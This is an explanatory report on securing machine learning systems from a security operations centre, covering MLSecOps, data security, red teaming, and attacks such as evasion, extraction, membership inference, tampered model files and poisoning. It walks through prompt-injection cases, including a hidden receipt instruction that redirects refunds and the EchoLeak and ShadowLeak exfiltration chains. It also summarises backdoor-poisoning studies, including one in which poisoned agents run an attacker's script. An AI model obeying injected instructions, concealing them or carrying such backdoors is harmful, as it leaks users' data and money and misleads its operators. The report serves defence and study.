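# Securing AI systems from a security operations centre: data security, MLSecOps and red teaming in one programme

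## What is a security operations centre, and what does it add to protect machine learning?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools and procedures, that monitors an organisation's computer systems, detects attacks on them and responds. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit company, describes the SOC as the operational focal point for that work. Some organisations run their own SOC. Others buy the service, or pay a supplier to do the monitoring and keep decisions about incidents in house.

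For most of their history, SOCs have watched laptops, servers, networks and ordinary applications. Many organisations now also run machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A SOC already has staff on shift, a central store of logs and a rehearsed way of responding, which are all useful when someone attacks a model. But it tends not to know which data the model learned from, who released the current version, what people asked the model or how it answered.

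### How a log entry becomes an investigation

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs operate day and night. Analysts usually work in tiers. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders whom no alert has caught (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a fourth tier for the people who manage the centre. Larger SOCs also employ detection engineers, who write the rules that produce the alerts. In smaller firms, the team rarely exceeds six people and generally looks after the firewalls too, according to Dunham's practitioner account, *Security Operations Centers*.

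A SOC's central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management), which collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. A detection rule checks telemetry, the records a system emits about what it does, and raises an alert when a set condition is met. The logs must first be converted to a common format, because products name the same field differently. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of "src_ip" in one product and "sourceAddress" in another. A SIEM is only part of a SOC, which also needs people to read the alerts and procedures to tell them what to do next. Many buyers believe that the SIEM alone gives them a SOC, which *Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre* (Onwubiko and Ouazzane, 2022) calls a misconception.

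*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this sequence with a real ticket from a university's SOC, where the researchers spent fourteen months and two of them worked as tier 1 analysts. On 6 July 2026 a sensor detected a machine inside the network opening an encrypted connection to an outside server. The server's name consisted of four common words joined by hyphens, under a domain that the internet company Cloudflare uses for its "tunnels", which let someone outside reach an internal machine that has no public address. The service is legitimate, but a group known as BlueAlpha has used it to control computers it had broken into. The detection rule therefore matched on the pattern of the name, and the SOC had to find out whether anyone had authorised the traffic.

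An analyst cannot answer that from the alert alone. In this SOC, analysts worked through such a ticket with a series of lookups, each depending on the last. Threat-intelligence services showed whether the outside address had a bad reputation. The SIEM showed which internal address had contacted it at that time. A record of address assignments identified the device using that internal address, and a device register linked the device to a person. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spent only a small fraction of the time deciding whether the event was an intrusion or harmless, and much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next.

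If the analyst finds an attack, responders follow a playbook, the written steps for one kind of incident. The steps may include isolating a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a password. Some SOCs automate parts of a playbook. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured automation can treat normal behaviour as an incident and cut off a working service. It advises organisations to get their log analysis right first.

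Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, even a very good filter passes mostly false alerts. Suppose a million alerts include 100 real ones, and a filter catches 99% of the real alerts and wrongly passes 1% of the harmless ones. It passes 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one in a hundred of the alerts that reach an analyst is an attack. Any new rule about a model's behaviour adds alerts to the analysts' queue.

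Many security operations centres already receive more alerts than they can investigate, though the figures deserve some suspicion. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute study in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and had seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the study. The figures imply nearly 230 investigations per person per day, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, so either software did much of the investigating or many of the investigations were cursory.

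### What the SOC cannot see

A SOC watches only the systems that someone has connected to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organisation with twelve directory servers, only ten of which send logs, leaving the SIEM with a blind spot at the other two. Onwubiko and Ouazzane call connecting a service "onboarding" and treat it as a project in its own right. The team learns how the service works and what could go wrong with it, arranges for it to produce logs, tests the result and hands it over to the analysts.

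The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, found that only 45% of SOCs fully or partially monitor "nontraditional" assets such as industrial controllers and connected devices. Machine learning models are a different kind of asset, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many SOCs monitor them, but it does suggest that SOCs are slow to take on systems outside the usual office network.

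A SOC can help protect a model because an attack on the model may begin with a stolen password or a compromised laptop, which leaves traces in the SOC's logs. In *To SOC or not to SOC*, David S, a security architect at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that some services built entirely from a cloud provider's managed components can do without a full SOC. The team that runs such a service can monitor it, and will often recognise odd behaviour sooner than a general analyst would. The argument partly applies to machine learning, since data scientists know their model far better than a tier 1 analyst does. David S still sees a role for central SOCs, partly because they can spot one attacker probing several services.

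A hypothetical bank runs two machine learning systems, a fraud model and a support agent. The fraud model scores every card payment, and the bank holds payments that score above a threshold. The bank retrains this model every night on recent payments and customers' fraud reports. The support agent is a language model that can act through tools. It reads customers' mail, searches a collection of the bank's policy documents (a retrieval store) and can issue refunds. The bank's SOC has eight people, and its SIEM receives logs from servers, laptops and the staff login system, but nothing yet from the fraud model or the agent.

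### The life of a model

The bank builds and updates its fraud model in a repeating cycle. It gathers the amount, time, merchant and device of past payments, with a label marking each payment as fraudulent or honest. It trains a model on these examples, and engineers test the model on payments it has not seen. If the model does well enough, they release it into the payment system, where it scores live payments. Customers dispute some of those payments, which yields new labels, and the bank trains the model again the next night. Engineers call building, releasing, running and retraining models MLOps, short for machine learning operations. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from a foundation for the security of open-source software, divides this cycle into nine stages.

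Training is the step that makes a model unlike other software. The engineers' code fixes the general form of a function *f*(*x*; *θ*), which takes a payment *x* and returns a fraud score. The score depends on a long list of numbers, *θ*, that nobody writes by hand. In a typical case, training searches for the *θ* that makes the average error over *n* past payments as small as possible:

minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* )

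Here *yᵢ* is the label of payment *i*, and *L* measures how far the model's score is from that label. If someone changes enough labels or adds enough payments, the search can end at a different *θ*, which gives the bank a different model even though its code is unchanged.

In an ordinary program, a security reviewer can find the line that holds any payment over £5,000 from a new device and see who edited it, but the fraud model contains no such line. A thief can add "honest" examples to the next night's training data without breaking into anything, by making hundreds of small payments that nobody disputes. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker places or alters data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. A worse model in the morning would not prove an attack, because, as OpenSSF notes, models also lose accuracy when the world drifts away from their training data. Customers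 may have started their holiday shopping, for example.

The bank rents the support agent's language model from a supplier rather than training one itself. The text of the bank's instructions, policy documents and customer emails steers the agent from day to day. In an attack known as prompt injection, an email contains an instruction aimed at the agent, which the agent may wrongly obey. A log of code changes would therefore miss much of what shapes the agent's behaviour, too.

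### Three sets of controls, and someone to watch them

In security, a control is any technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Controls for machine learning fall roughly into data security, MLSecOps and red teaming.

Data security governs who may read and change the data that a model learns from or looks up. It also records the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it. Reading the data can be as much of a problem as changing it. ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, reported on a 2024 talk in which Natalia Semenova of Nvidia described a chatbot that advises employees on their pay. Without added controls, an employee can ask what the chief information officer will earn next month, and the bot will answer because it has access to everybody's records. The chatbot needs an equivalent of the controls that restrict each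 user of a conventional database to certain rows.

MLSecOps is MLOps with security controls at each stage. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) reviews existing advice, including scanning software dependencies for known flaws, testing third-party models, and signing models to prevent tampering. At the bank, the release step would block a fraud model without a valid signature.

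Red teaming means attacking a system, with authorisation, to find out how it fails. Testers might write to the bank's support agent as customers and try to persuade it to give them refunds they are not owed. MITRE lists red teaming among the functions that a SOC can add once its incident response is mature, along with purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders check side by side whether each attack is detected. Most of the people Dunham speaks to keep their red team well apart from the SOC, but he sees good results where the two cooperate. This makes sense because a report about an attack often describes what the attacker did but not what it looks like in the logs, so detection engineers have to re-create the attack before they can write a rule for it.

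Monitoring and incident response connect these controls and are the SOC's main contribution. Of the 13 sources that Calefato and colleagues reviewed, nine recommend monitoring models and pipelines through metrics and logs, making it the most common recommendation. Only two recommend preparing for security incidents. The sample is small, and these counts show how often a practice is recommended, not whether it works. Still, an alert is of little use if nobody has decided who reads it overnight, or whether that person may restore yesterday's fraud model or revoke the agent's permission to issue refunds. A SOC has the staff and routines to decide this in advance. It can also connect two weak signals, such as an odd login by a data engineer and a sudden change in the training data an hour later.

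### Securing machine learning, and using it for security

People often confuse protecting machine learning with using it to protect other things. ISC2 describes MLSecOps as "the precise opposite" of applying machine learning to security operations. The SANS Institute found in 2026 that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools, and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Those figures cover tools that help analysts do their work, not how many SOCs defend their organisation's own models. The evidence on defending models is thinner and older. In a live poll at Semenova's talk, 14% of the audience had MLSecOps in their business and almost half had no plans for it.

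Using machine learning for security sometimes overlaps with securing machine learning. Onwubiko and Ouazzane list web fraud detection among the tools of SOCs in finance, so the analysts at the invented bank may already see the fraud model's verdicts on their screens. Analysts who read those verdicts are using machine learning for security, but they can do so for years without securing the model itself by checking whether someone has tampered with it.

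### An unsettled name

The term MLSecOps builds on DevOps, DevSecOps and MLOps. DevOps joined software development with operations so that firms could release software faster. Security lagged behind, so DevSecOps put security checks into the process from the start instead of at the end. MLOps applied the ideas of DevOps to machine learning models, and MLSecOps adds security to MLOps as DevSecOps did to DevOps.

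In 2024, Calefato and colleagues looked for a widely accepted definition of MLOps security in the literature and did not find one. They searched academic papers and practitioners' articles for both MLSecOps and the competing term, SecMLOps. Of 60 promising results, 13 were usable, 12 from practitioners and one from academia. In the academic source, Zhang and Jaskolka prefer SecMLOps and define it as "the explicit consideration and integration of security within the whole MLOps life cycle". One practitioner's definition adds the privacy of training data and the infrastructure on which models run. Another covers processes, tools and best practices for securing models "at scale".

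Later writing has not settled the matter. *SecMLOps* (2026) uses the academic name for its framework, while OpenSSF uses the practitioners' name, MLSecOps. In the column *MLSecOps*, Kelley, the security chief of the vendor Protect AI, calls MLSecOps a comprehensive framework, but later says that it is more than a framework and requires a change of culture. All these versions call for security at every stage of a model's life, and most count the monitoring of released models as one of the stages.

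The dispute over terminology reflects a disagreement about how much of AI security is new. Kelley says that traditional software security cannot fully address the risks of AI. ISC2 says that security teams have always used the components of MLSecOps, such as access management, threat modelling and digital signing, and that the difficulty is applying them to unfamiliar technology. Calefato and colleagues take a middle position. Established practice covers some of the 15 risks they collected, and the risks specific to machine learning mostly concern managing data and models.

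## Which attacks on machine learning systems do ordinary security tools miss?

Ordinary security tools mostly look for things that should not be there, such as a known malicious file, a login from an unexpected country or a connection to a server with a bad reputation. Many attacks on machine learning contain nothing like this. The attacker submits something the system is designed to accept, such as a payment, a question or an email, and the harm comes from how the model responds. A SIEM may record the whole attack without any entry that looks wrong.

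### Evasion

In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. At the bank, a thief with a stolen card has to keep a payment's fraud score from exceeding the threshold *τ*, and so looks for a change *δ* to the payment *x* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) ≤ *τ*

while keeping the altered payment worth making. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and a £900 payment at 3 a.m. scores 0.86. Waiting until noon lowers the score by 0.05, and spending £100 less lowers it by another 0.03. The payment now scores 0.78 and goes through.

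A thief with a copy of the model could calculate its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature of the payment would change the score, and therefore which features are most worth altering. A thief without a copy can experiment, because the bank reveals whether each payment went through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of an input to change, then tried candidate changes and kept the best. It notes that a real attacker could instead pick the changes at random and otherwise use the same method.

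If the bank sent its payment logs to the SIEM, they would show an £800 card payment at noon. Nobody guessed a password and no computer ran an unfamiliar program. A run of refused payments beforehand might stand out, but honest customers have cards refused too. Some evasion attacks don't pass through a network. The copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, includes patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts to confuse a model that reads camera images.

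### Copying a model, or learning what it was trained on

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour through its answers. The attacker sends *m* inputs, records the score for each and trains a second model *g*, with its own numbers *φ*, to give the same scores:

minimise over *φ*: (1/*m*) Σ *L*( *g*(*xᵢ*; *φ*), *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) )

The attacker trains a copy of the bank's model the same way the bank trained the original, but uses the model's scores instead of customers' fraud reports. This requires permission to query the model, a supply of plausible inputs and enough time or money to send them. Exact scores help the attacker more than a bare "held" or "approved".

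Suppose the bank sells shops a service that returns a fraud score before they ship an order. A criminal registers as a shop, submits 200,000 invented payments and uses the scores to train a copy of the model. The criminal can then calculate gradients on the copy and test ways to evade detection in private, so the bank sees only the finished attempt. If the SIEM received the service's access log, it would show a valid customer key and the number of requests. A simple volume rule would catch 200,000 requests in an hour, but 2,000 a day for a hundred days might look like a busy shop.

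An attacker can also use a model's answers to infer what was in its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Training reduces the model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was one of them. At the bank, someone who knows the details of a neighbour's payment could submit them to the scoring service. A very confident "fraud" score might mean that the neighbour had reported the payment, but it might equally mean that any model would confidently score that payment as fraud. In model inversion, the attacker goes further and tries to reconstruct features of the training data from the model's answers. Language models also sometimes repeat passages they have memorised from their training data, which is a problem for data security.

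Membership inference can take only a few queries per person, so a rule that counts requests is less likely to catch it than to catch extraction. In the access log, the queries would look like a shop's routine requests for a score.

### Prompt injection

The bank's support agent has a different weakness, which is that its language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, divides a language model's input into three parts: the developer's instructions *s*, the user's message *u* and the data *d*, which includes retrieved documents, emails and tool output. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to read, but it receives all three as text.

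In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes the hostile instruction into *u*. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts it in *d*. Suppose a shop adds a line of white type on a white background to its receipts, telling any support agent to refund the purchase to an account the shop controls. A customer disputes a £480 charge and forwards the receipt. The agent reads the line and sends the money to the shop's account.

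The shop only has to get the agent to read its text. It doesn't need an account with the bank or any knowledge of how the model works. The mail filter logs a customer forwarding a receipt with no malware in it, and the refund system logs a refund that the agent had permission to make, but neither log connects the refund to the sentence that caused it.

Blocking suspicious phrases catches the crudest attempts at prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a text of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take about 10²⁵⁰ forms. Successful attacks follow far fewer patterns, such as faking a message from the system or inventing a reason to comply, but an attacker can reword each pattern endlessly. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

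In two public contests whose data Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their aim. But an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 35 different ones would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation only illustrates why a low success rate is little reassurance, because real attempts are not independent and the bank's agent may be easier or harder to fool than the contest systems.

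A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, while a jailbreak tries to get content that a model's safety training taught it to refuse, though people often use "jailbreak" for both. An injection that obtains an undeserved refund breaks the bank's rules but involves no forbidden content, so a filter for harmful content could let it through.

### Tampered model files

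An attacker can tamper with a model file in two ways. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so the attacker can hide malicious code there. The attacker can also change the model's learned parameters to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Either attack requires write access to the organisation's model store or a way to get the organisation to download a tampered model.

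Ordinary tools have a fair chance of catching malicious code in a model file. If loading the bank's new fraud model starts a command shell and contacts an unknown server, security software on that machine may well raise an alert. The tools are much less likely to catch changes to the model's parameters. Suppose an intruder replaces the fraud model with one that gives a low fraud score to every payment at one merchant. The SIEM might show that an engineer's account wrote a file to the model store at 2 a.m., but the nightly retraining also writes one then. Accuracy on the test payments would barely change, because few of them involve that merchant. A signature check at release could stop the swap if the intruder could not also sign files.

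### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP divide the field

Three public references give security teams names for these attacks. One is AI 100-2, the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST published the current edition in March 2025, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026). The taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as the fraud model, from generative ones, such as the support agent. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which include extraction and membership inference. For generative systems, they are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

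MITRE ATLAS is organised by the stages of an attack. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusion methods, it groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains case studies that break real attacks and research demonstrations into tactics and techniques.

OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of common web application flaws, ranks weaknesses in the application itself. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications since 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes through the 2025 edition and calls prompt injection distinctive because it "is not a bug". The list also includes "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than its job requires. OWASP has a separate list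 for agents, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) cites 2026 editions of both.

Under NIST's scheme, the dishonest receipt is an indirect prompt injection against a generative system. In ATLAS it would be a chain of techniques, from writing the hidden text to making the agent use its refund tool. An OWASP review would find two flaws, the injection itself and the agent's permission to pay a refund into an account that did not belong to the customer. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that these schemes share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. For a SOC, ATLAS is probably the easiest to adopt, since many analysts already label detection rules with ATT&CK techniques. OWASP's lists are more useful to the developers who have to fix the agent.

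In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that security analysts needed a searchable catalogue of attacks on models, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. ATLAS now provides such a catalogue, and it has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for November. An undated page from EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The figure of 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which MITRE counts separately, so ATLAS has not necessarily doubled in size.

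Much of the new material in 2026 concerns agents. The security firm Zenity, which contributed to the year's first update, lists new techniques for stealing passwords through an agent's tools, planting false data where an agent will read it, and using an agent to destroy files. "AI agent clickbait" lures a web-browsing agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code. In February, Sundar (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE had analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. The ATLAS team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, and a SOC could sensibly write its first rules for these.

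*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases of the catalogue and published its first "rapid response" report on emerging incidents. The website now lets users filter techniques by maturity, which means how strong the evidence is that anyone uses them. A technique rated "feasible" has worked in research. An eight-person SOC can use the filter to put these techniques last.

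Attacks on AI increasingly overlap with ordinary intrusion. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found 33 ATT&CK techniques that ATLAS explicitly cross-references, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) says that the October release of ATT&CK adds AI-focused techniques. OWASP's entry numbers change between editions, so a SOC that labels its alerts with them should also record the edition. For example, "LLM06" meant disclosure of sensitive information in the 2023 list and excessive agency in the 2025 list.

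### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. A single email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the victim clicking anything, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct in *EchoLeak*. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June.

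The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as ordinary business text for a human reader, so Microsoft's prompt injection classifier did not catch them. They also told Copilot not to mention the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's documents.

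Copilot then followed the instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image and including the image in its answer. Copilot's output filter normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common link format that puts the address at the end of the text. When the answer appeared, the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which would have sent the details to the attacker's server.

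As another safeguard, the software loaded images only from approved addresses, so the attack used a Microsoft Teams preview service that was on the approved list and would fetch any address passed to it. The employee's software contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker.

A typical SOC would have had little evidence of the attack. The email carried no malware, and Copilot read documents that the employee was entitled to read. The outgoing request went to a Microsoft address that office computers contact all day, so an analyst who ran the usual reputation check would have found a trusted company. A rule could in principle flag unusually long requests to the preview service, if the SOC could read the encrypted traffic, but nobody had a reason to write one before the flaw became known. No existing rule connected the parts of the attack that were visible in separate systems.

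A similar attack, ShadowLeak, left a SOC even less evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The agent ran on the supplier's servers, so the request carrying the stolen data might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or computer.

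Both cases were demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft reported no known attack on customers through EchoLeak, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats ShadowLeak the same way. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an injected email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak.

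### Do real attackers use these methods?

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed security staff at 28 organisations and found them more worried about conventional attacks than attacks on models. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," one analyst said, meaning emails tailored to a particular victim and malicious software on a computer. The same analyst called attacks on models "futuristic". When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, six model theft and only two evasion. Of the 25 that answered a question about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. The sample leaned towards security-conscious firms and the interviews predate today's language-model agents, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest.

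*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers had published many powerful mathematical attacks, but actual attackers used simple tactics, so practitioners gave low priority to defences against the mathematical ones. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of one that depended on gradients.

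Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a working phishing detector at a security company. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers explain this by saying that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the fewest resources.

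Apruzzese and colleagues have better evidence about attackers' methods than about how often they use them. An incident database contains only the attacks that someone noticed and reported, and a defender who sees a successful evasion usually can't tell how the attacker found it. They concede that they cannot yet prove their claim. The phishing pages do show that attackers evade models in practice, even if they do it by guessing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for models that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see those models' gradients or easily query them, and simple changes made blindly are more practical than gradient-based attacks. The bank's thief works this way when he tries a smaller amount at a different time of day.

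Some practitioners go further and say that many AI incidents begin with stolen passwords or exposed servers rather than an attack on the model. This is plausible, because someone who can log in to the bank's model store does not need to extract the model through 200,000 queries. But the evidence is mostly indirect, and none of it supports a percentage. The overlap between ATLAS and ATT&CK shows that ordinary intrusion can be part of an attack on AI, but not how often it is. The analyst quoted in 2020 was talking about threats to the whole organisation.

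The strongest reply is that agents give attackers an easier method and a larger reward. A prompt injection requires no gradients, no stolen password and very little skill, so by Apruzzese and colleagues' own reasoning it should appeal to real attackers. An agent can also send data or money, whereas a fraud model can only return a score. Damianakis and Psounis list flaws that suppliers have confirmed, including one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that let an attacker run code. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

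Those figures show that people are planting injections, but not how many succeed. The scan found about one injection per 100,000 addresses, and some of those may be harmless. Agents make the two kinds of attack harder to separate, because an injected instruction can make an agent reveal the passwords stored in its tools, which the attacker then uses to log in.

This suggests that the bank should start with the accounts that can change the fraud model or the agent, because the SOC already knows how to watch logins and a single stolen password could expose either system. The agent's email and refund tool should come next. The bank should also expect thieves to test the fraud model by trial and error, but it can postpone defences that work only against gradient-based attacks.

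## How is the data that a model learns from and reads kept secure?

Protecting the accounts that can change a model is not enough, because people without those accounts can still change its data. The bank's customers add to the fraud model's training data whenever they pay for something, and anyone who knows the support address can send text that the agent will read. Much of this data is also private, so the bank has to protect it from theft as well as tampering.

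It should begin with an inventory that gives each collection of data an owner and a level of sensitivity. The two systems use four collections:

| Data | At the bank | What a thief could learn | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past payments and fraud labels | Customers' spending | Which payments the model scores as fraud |
| Retrieval store | Policy documents | Internal rules, such as refund limits | The policy that the agent follows |
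| Prompts and files | Customers' emails and attachments | Account numbers, identity documents | The agent's next action |
| Logs | Records of all of these | Much of the other three, in one place | The evidence of an attack |

Official guidance on securing this data comes from the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American intelligence agency wrote with the FBI, the US cyber security agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May and says it is mainly for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices: use reliable sources and record provenance, verify that data is intact, sign revisions, run on trusted infrastructure, classify data and restrict access, encrypt it, store it securely, apply privacy techniques,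 delete it securely, and keep reassessing the risk. Most of these would suit any sensitive database, but the advice on classification also covers an AI system's output, which should generally have the same classification as its input. The agent's summary of a confidential memo is therefore confidential too.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *Data Security within AI Environments* on 3 December 2025. This guide for practitioners maps AI data risks to the Alliance's list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. It also covers privacy laws, insecure labelling of training data, and employees' use of unmonitored AI tools.

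### How poisoning changes a model

Suppose a thief wants to use stolen cards late at night at one online electronics shop. The bank's training data contains 50 similar payments, of which 45 were fraudulent. A model that learned the local rate of fraud would score the next such payment at 45/50 = 0.90, above the bank's threshold of 0.80. The thief then makes seven late-night purchases there with his own cards. Nobody disputes them, so the bank labels them honest and includes them in the next night's training. The rate falls to 45/57, or about 0.79, and a payment with a stolen card goes through.

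A real fraud model combines many features, so the thief would probably need more than seven purchases, and cheap ones might not help him with expensive ones. But the millions of ordinary payments elsewhere in the data do little to protect this part of it.

An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a language model. They write documents in which a chosen trigger phrase always precedes the behaviour they want, then put those documents where a developer will collect them. Training adjusts the model to predict what follows the trigger in those documents. The phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model behaves normally in tests that leave it out.

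### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and gave some of the smaller ones half or double that amount.

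Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, the trigger phrase, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

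The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. This weakens one piece of advice the NSA and its partners had given five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. A likely reason is that the extra clean examples never contain the trigger,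 so they don't train the model to stop responding to it.

The study has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Anthropic also points out that getting documents into a training set has always been harder for attackers than producing enough of them.

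### Does the number hold up?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get documents in. They simulated planting comments on web pages, using a sample of about 182,000 pages from a public crawl. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages. Software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for language and quality then passed 5.5% of those:

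0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to place 250 documents. Trying only pages with comments would reduce that to about 6,300, though some sites would block the posts. Software can post to either number of pages. Both estimates depend on a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

An attacker who gets data into a training set also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour that company. But after post-training on clean data, their two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect.

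The poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proved more durable. It trained models to respond to a certain kind of file path with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The researchers then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training text, or roughly half a million documents, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. It performed about as well as a clean model on ordinary tasks, so a normal evaluation would not have exposed the backdoor. With only 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked, and with 2,500, the highest success rate in the main tests was 1.4%. These low-dose results come from single runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they make it hard to assume that 250 documents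 are enough for any backdoor.

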